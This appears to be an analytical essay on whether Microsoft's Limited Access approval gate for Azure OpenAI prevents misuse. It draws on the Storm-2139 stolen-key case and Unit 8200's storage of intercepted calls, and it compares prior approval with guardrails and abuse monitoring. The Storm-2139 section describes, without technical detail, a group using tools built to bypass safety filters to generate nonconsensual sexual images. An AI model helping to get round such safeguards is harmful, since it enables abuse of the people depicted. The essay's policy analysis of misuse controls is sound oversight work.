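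Even so, Microsoft gave no registration requirement in its May 2025 release note for Sora, OpenAI's video generator, although realistic video is about as useful for deception as realistic images. The risk of misuse also doesn't explain why Microsoft favoured Enterprise Agreement customers for gpt-image-1, since it is hard to tell from a customer's type of contract whether it will make deceptive pictures. Microsoft may have been giving its larger customers priority as well as limiting misuse.

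Scarce capacity clearly affected access in the early years. GPT-4 and o1 both had waiting lists, and high demand seems to be one reason Microsoft turned away unmanaged customers in 2023. Capacity may also explain the later rules for o1-mini. By May 2026, it was open by default in "Global Standard" deployments, which send requests to whichever data centre has room. In deployments tied to one region, only some customers from the original limited release could use it. The model was the same in both, so a difference in danger can't explain the different rules. However, Microsoft might just have left an old regional offer unchanged.

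Limited capacity is a weaker explanation for the approval requirements in 2026, because the GPT-5.5 quotas show that Microsoft could ration computing power without a Limited Access form. Astra might be a partial exception, since Microsoft's first announcement offered only pay-as-you-go deployments and the revised one added reserved capacity. That change could reflect growing supply, but it could also be part of an ordinary product launch.

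For text models since late 2024, I think the launch schedule best explains how long an approval requirement lasted. The requirement for gpt-5 was gone from the model list by May 2026, the one for GPT-5.4 (if it existed) lasted at most two months, and Astra's lasted a few days. GPT-5.6 didn't need a temporary requirement because Microsoft announced it at general availability. Capability still affects the schedule, since OpenAI was cautious with Astra because of its hacking skills. But GitHub offered Astra to paying customers just one day after the launch, which makes it less likely that Microsoft was restricting public access on its own judgement. The comparison is imperfect because GitHub controls the Copilot application, while Azure customers build their own.

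The schedule does not explain why some approval requirements stayed. Microsoft kept requiring approval for its image models long after their launch. In May 2026 it also still required a separate application for computer-use-preview, an experimental model whose training data ended in October 2023, but not for GPT-5.5, which can also operate a computer. If Microsoft were restricting computer use because of the risk, it would have made more sense to require one for the newer model too.

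## Does the gate prevent misuse?

Prior approval probably stops some misuse, but Microsoft has published nothing that shows how much. It did not prevent two well-documented cases of misuse on Azure. In the first, a group allegedly used keys stolen from customers whom Microsoft had presumably approved. The second mainly concerned data storage, which customers can buy without submitting a Limited Access form.

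### What approval adds to an ordinary account

Anyone who opens an Azure account must already give an accurate name, location and contact details and accept Microsoft's customer agreement, according to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), a filing from the first case. But these details are easy to fake. A criminal group in Vietnam created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts, some of which other criminals used for fraud and extortion, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*.

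Limited Access lets Microsoft refuse applicants before they have done any harm. It also ties use to an organisation Microsoft can contact if something looks wrong, since applicants need a work email address and usually a Microsoft account team. Applicants also declare their purpose in writing, so Microsoft can end a customer's access for breaking that declaration without proving that anybody was hurt.

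The researcher Toby Shevlane argued for this approach in general in a 2022 paper on "structured access", saying that developers who keep an AI system under their control, instead of releasing copies, can let people use it while restricting how they do so. But limits on what people may use a system for are only useful if the developer can tell when somebody breaks them.

A registration form doesn't do much to prevent misuse. Microsoft approves a customer on the basis of a plan, and the customer may do something else a month later. The customer's own users might be thousands of strangers typing into a chatbot, and the code of conduct makes the customer responsible for detecting the fraudulent ones. The form also can't show whether the person using a customer's password is the customer.

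*Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020) proposed that companies selling AI services look for patterns of use that could signal misuse, which could fill part of this gap. A declared purpose would make such patterns easier to interpret. For example, a bank that registered to check customers' faces at sign-in should mostly be comparing one face with one stored photograph, so a run of searches through a large group of faces would be a reason to ask questions.

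Javadi and colleagues also raised legal and technical challenges. Privacy is an obvious difficulty, because a provider has to watch its customers more closely to catch more misuse, and Microsoft has promised many of them that it won't.

### Storm-2139 and the stolen keys

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that somebody was using its customers' API keys to generate illicit content, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. An API key works like a password that the customer's software sends with each request, and Azure treats whoever sends it as the customer. Microsoft concluded that the thieves had collected the keys from public websites, where customers had presumably left them by mistake.

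CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* reports that Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, who it believed lived in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It calls the group Storm-2139.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group in which some members wrote the tools, others adapted them and sold access, often at several price levels, and users made the images. Microsoft alleges that the group used Azure OpenAI to generate thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities without their consent, using software designed to get around the service's safety measures. Microsoft also sued three users who had gained access but did not appear to have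 made anything that broke its content rules.

Microsoft still required general registration when it discovered the misuse, so it had presumably vetted the organisations whose stolen keys the group used. This did not stop the thieves, who could use the owners' approved access without applying for their own.

In the February 2025 filing, Microsoft still called Azure OpenAI as a whole "a Limited Access service". Either general registration lasted longer than the other evidence suggests, or Microsoft's lawyers used an outdated description.

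The case can be read as a partial success for the gate, but Azure's registration form is unlikely to be the main reason members of the network turned to theft. Microsoft would almost certainly have rejected an application to make sexual images of celebrities, so people who might otherwise have signed up had to steal access. But using a stolen key also charges the usage to someone else, which is a good reason to steal one even from a service that anybody can join. Microsoft says members of the network also had tools for using Google's cloud and several other companies' AI services, along with what appeared to be stolen Google keys.

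Microsoft obtained a court order allowing it to seize a website that it considered instrumental to the scheme, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). Microsoft reported that suspected members then began blaming one another, some of them in emails to its lawyers. It also said it was preparing to refer the matter to law enforcement in the United States and elsewhere.

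It is less clear how the case ended. In its summary of past operations, which runs to June 2026, Microsoft says it cut off the group's revenue but mentions no arrests or court judgment. For two other cases, it does report arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt.

### The Israeli military's use of Azure

In the second case, Microsoft knew its customer was Israel's defence ministry, which it had supplied for years. Press reports in early 2025 described the Israeli military's growing use of Microsoft's cloud and AI services during the war in Gaza. In May, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that anybody had used its technology to target or harm people there. It acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

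On 6 August, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call alleged that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. According to Amnesty International, the system held millions of civilian calls from Gaza and the West Bank, which the unit could replay and analyse.

Nine days later, Microsoft announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from an independent consultancy. Microsoft said its standard terms prohibited this kind of use.

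On 25 September, Microsoft disabled a set of cloud and AI services used by a unit within the ministry. It had found preliminary evidence supporting the press reports, according to a Reuters story carried by Dawn, *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025). The evidence included the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services, according to an announcement by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, quoted in Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure*.

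Smith said the reviewers used Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts and internal messages, and did not open the customer's files. Microsoft could measure the ministry's storage use but could not see what was stored. Smith also thanked the Guardian, some of whose sources had information that Microsoft could not check because of its privacy commitments. eWeek's *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry’s Azure Access After Surveillance Report* says the ministry had kept the recordings in a closed-off Azure environment.

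Microsoft continued to supply the ministry with other products, including some for security and military purposes, as Amnesty International pointed out. The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the recordings out of the Netherlands in August and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft did not discuss the case in its September 2026 transparency report, but it did report updating its whistleblower policy, partly to cover concerns about AI. That change could bring a similar problem to light sooner.

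Limited Access does not seem to have played any part. Storage is not on Microsoft's list of gated services, and Microsoft acted under the general terms that apply to every customer. OpenAI's models are a possible exception. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military had been using them through Azure, which would have required approval if general registration was still in force at the time. But Smith did not identify the AI services involved in the surveillance, so there is no good reason to conclude that the unit broke a declaration it had made on a form.

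A gate on storage might not have changed much either. The ministry could have written "secure data storage" on the form, which would have been true but given Microsoft almost no information. Reviewers who asked good questions might have learned more, particularly about such a large request from an intelligence agency, but they would still have depended on the answers they got.

### Microsoft publishes no figures on refusals

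Statistics on Limited Access would be better evidence than two cases, but Microsoft's transparency reports don't seem to include any. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) instead lists more than 450 sensitive uses reviews and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. In 2025, the company's security response centre received over 11,000 submissions, of which more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases.

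These figures don't include how many customers applied for Limited Access, how many Microsoft refused, or how many later lost their approval. Both types of review cover Microsoft's own projects. The cases closest to customer screening are the almost 30% of sensitive uses cases that involved custom systems Microsoft was building for particular customers. In the previous year's report, Microsoft also described reviews of its own systems, and 77% of sensitive uses consultations in 2024 concerned generative AI.

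Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports that the refusals Microsoft has publicised, including the California body-camera project, came from its internal reviews. They were not rejected applications for Limited Access.

Without figures, outsiders can't tell whether the gate turns away one applicant in a hundred or one in two. They would also need to know why applicants were refused. If Microsoft rejected most of them because they lacked an account team, a high refusal rate would mostly reflect its sales structure rather than safety concerns. A low number of revocations could mean that approved customers behave well or that Microsoft rarely checks. Application counts would also miss people who saw the form and gave up, although deterring them may be one of the gate's main benefits.

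### Large customers, other sellers and false declarations

Microsoft's eligibility criteria favour large customers, but a customer's size is a poor guide to its intentions. Developers who wanted looser filters for a sexual health charity were ineligible because they had no Microsoft account team. Israel's defence ministry was the kind of customer that account teams serve, and it could do far more damage than a small charity.

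The rule has a practical defence, since an account team already knows the customer and can question it easily, and a large company has a reputation to lose. Those are good reasons to approve managed customers faster, but weaker reasons to reject everybody else without considering their plans, as Microsoft appears to have done when "Unmanaged" was the only explanation it gave. An account team also has sales to protect, which may make it reluctant to ask an important customer awkward questions.

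Another objection is that OpenAI sells the same models directly, so a customer Microsoft rejects can often buy them elsewhere. This is a serious problem for any gate run by only one seller. The reported plan to move the Israeli recordings to Amazon shows how easily a determined customer might switch, even after years with one supplier.

But a customer who switches to another provider still faces some controls. OpenAI had its own content policy, filters and human monitoring for its image generator DALL·E, as Microsoft noted in its lawsuit. Microsoft is also responsible for what it sells, whatever its competitors do. If every company dropped its checks because customers could go elsewhere, no checks would remain. Still, if the aim is to reduce total misuse, registering every Azure customer for a model widely available elsewhere probably achieves little. Registration is easier to justify for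 a feature that few other companies offer, or that other sellers also restrict.

The objection that applicants can lie is harder to answer. Microsoft asks them to state their own purposes, and somebody planning fraud will select "customer service". Even a careful identity check can fail. *Computer Crime*, from internetcases, describes a case that a federal court in New York dealt with in May 2026. Criminals had used shell companies and forged government IDs to pass the identity checks of another Microsoft service, apparently the one that certifies software as trustworthy. Microsoft had revoked more than 200 certificates in October 2025, but the defendants carried on. That service was not part of Limited Access, but people willing to forge IDs would also lie about their intended use.

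A declaration is more useful with customers who are basically honest. A company that registers to verify its users' faces may later be tempted to analyse its shop's security footage, and the form gives its lawyers a reason to object. Forms can also help against liars if somebody compares them with actual use, and the monitoring that Javadi and colleagues proposed would help with that comparison. Microsoft says it may ask customers to verify their information again, but it doesn't publish how often it does or what it checks.

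### The gate compared with guardrails and abuse monitoring

Azure OpenAI had all three controls in 2024, and the Storm-2139 case tested each of them.

| Control | When it works | What it tends to miss | What happened with Storm-2139 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Before the first use | Anything that changes after approval | The group used other customers' keys |
| Guardrails | On every prompt and output | Harmful uses of innocent-looking content | The group got round them, Microsoft alleges |
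| Abuse monitoring | Over a period of use | Misuse that doesn't produce a suspicious pattern | Microsoft discovered the misuse, but the part this system played is unclear |

Guardrails are useful because they don't depend on who is asking. They can block a violent or sexual image whether the request comes from a bank, a teenager or someone using the bank's stolen key. They are much less useful when harmless content serves a harmful purpose. Transcribing a phone call involves the same steps in a call centre as in a surveillance programme, and neither use would in itself trigger a filter for hate and violence.

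Abuse monitoring can catch some of what the other two miss, including a sudden change in an account's activity after somebody steals its key. But it mainly looks for harmful content and attempts to bypass the filters, so it misses some of the same misuse as the guardrails. It also works after the misuse has happened, when the first images may already be circulating.

Prior approval is the only one of the three controls that starts with the intended use. It therefore suits face recognition reasonably well but suits a general language model poorly, because a single company might use the model for many different jobs and a filter can often recognise its worst outputs.

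For most language models, the remaining gate applies when customers ask to weaken the other controls. In a footnote to its complaint, Microsoft explained that modified abuse monitoring is meant for customers with confidential or legally regulated data where the likelihood of misuse is low. Microsoft has to judge that likelihood in advance, partly from what the applicant tells it, and will then have less information to check whether it was right. A mistaken approval is even more dangerous if the same customer is also allowed to turn off the filters. Checking customers at this point makes more sense than checking everybody, but this is also where a false declaration does the most damage.

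When general registration ended, Microsoft no longer had a written record of what new customers planned to do with most models. It also lost the rule against exceeding declared uses, which had let it act against a customer whose new use was worrying but not clearly forbidden. The code of conduct, the filters and abuse monitoring stayed in place.

The loss was probably small for misuse that filters can recognise, such as sexual images or violent threats. It may be larger for uses where each request looks ordinary on its own, such as ranking job applicants without human oversight or sorting through intercepted messages. Both could break the code of conduct, but the customer's declared purpose might have been Microsoft's only early warning. It is unknown how often customers declared such purposes, or whether Microsoft acted on them. Microsoft could help clarify this by publishing how many customers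 it suspended for confirmed abuse before and after the change, adjusted for growth in use.
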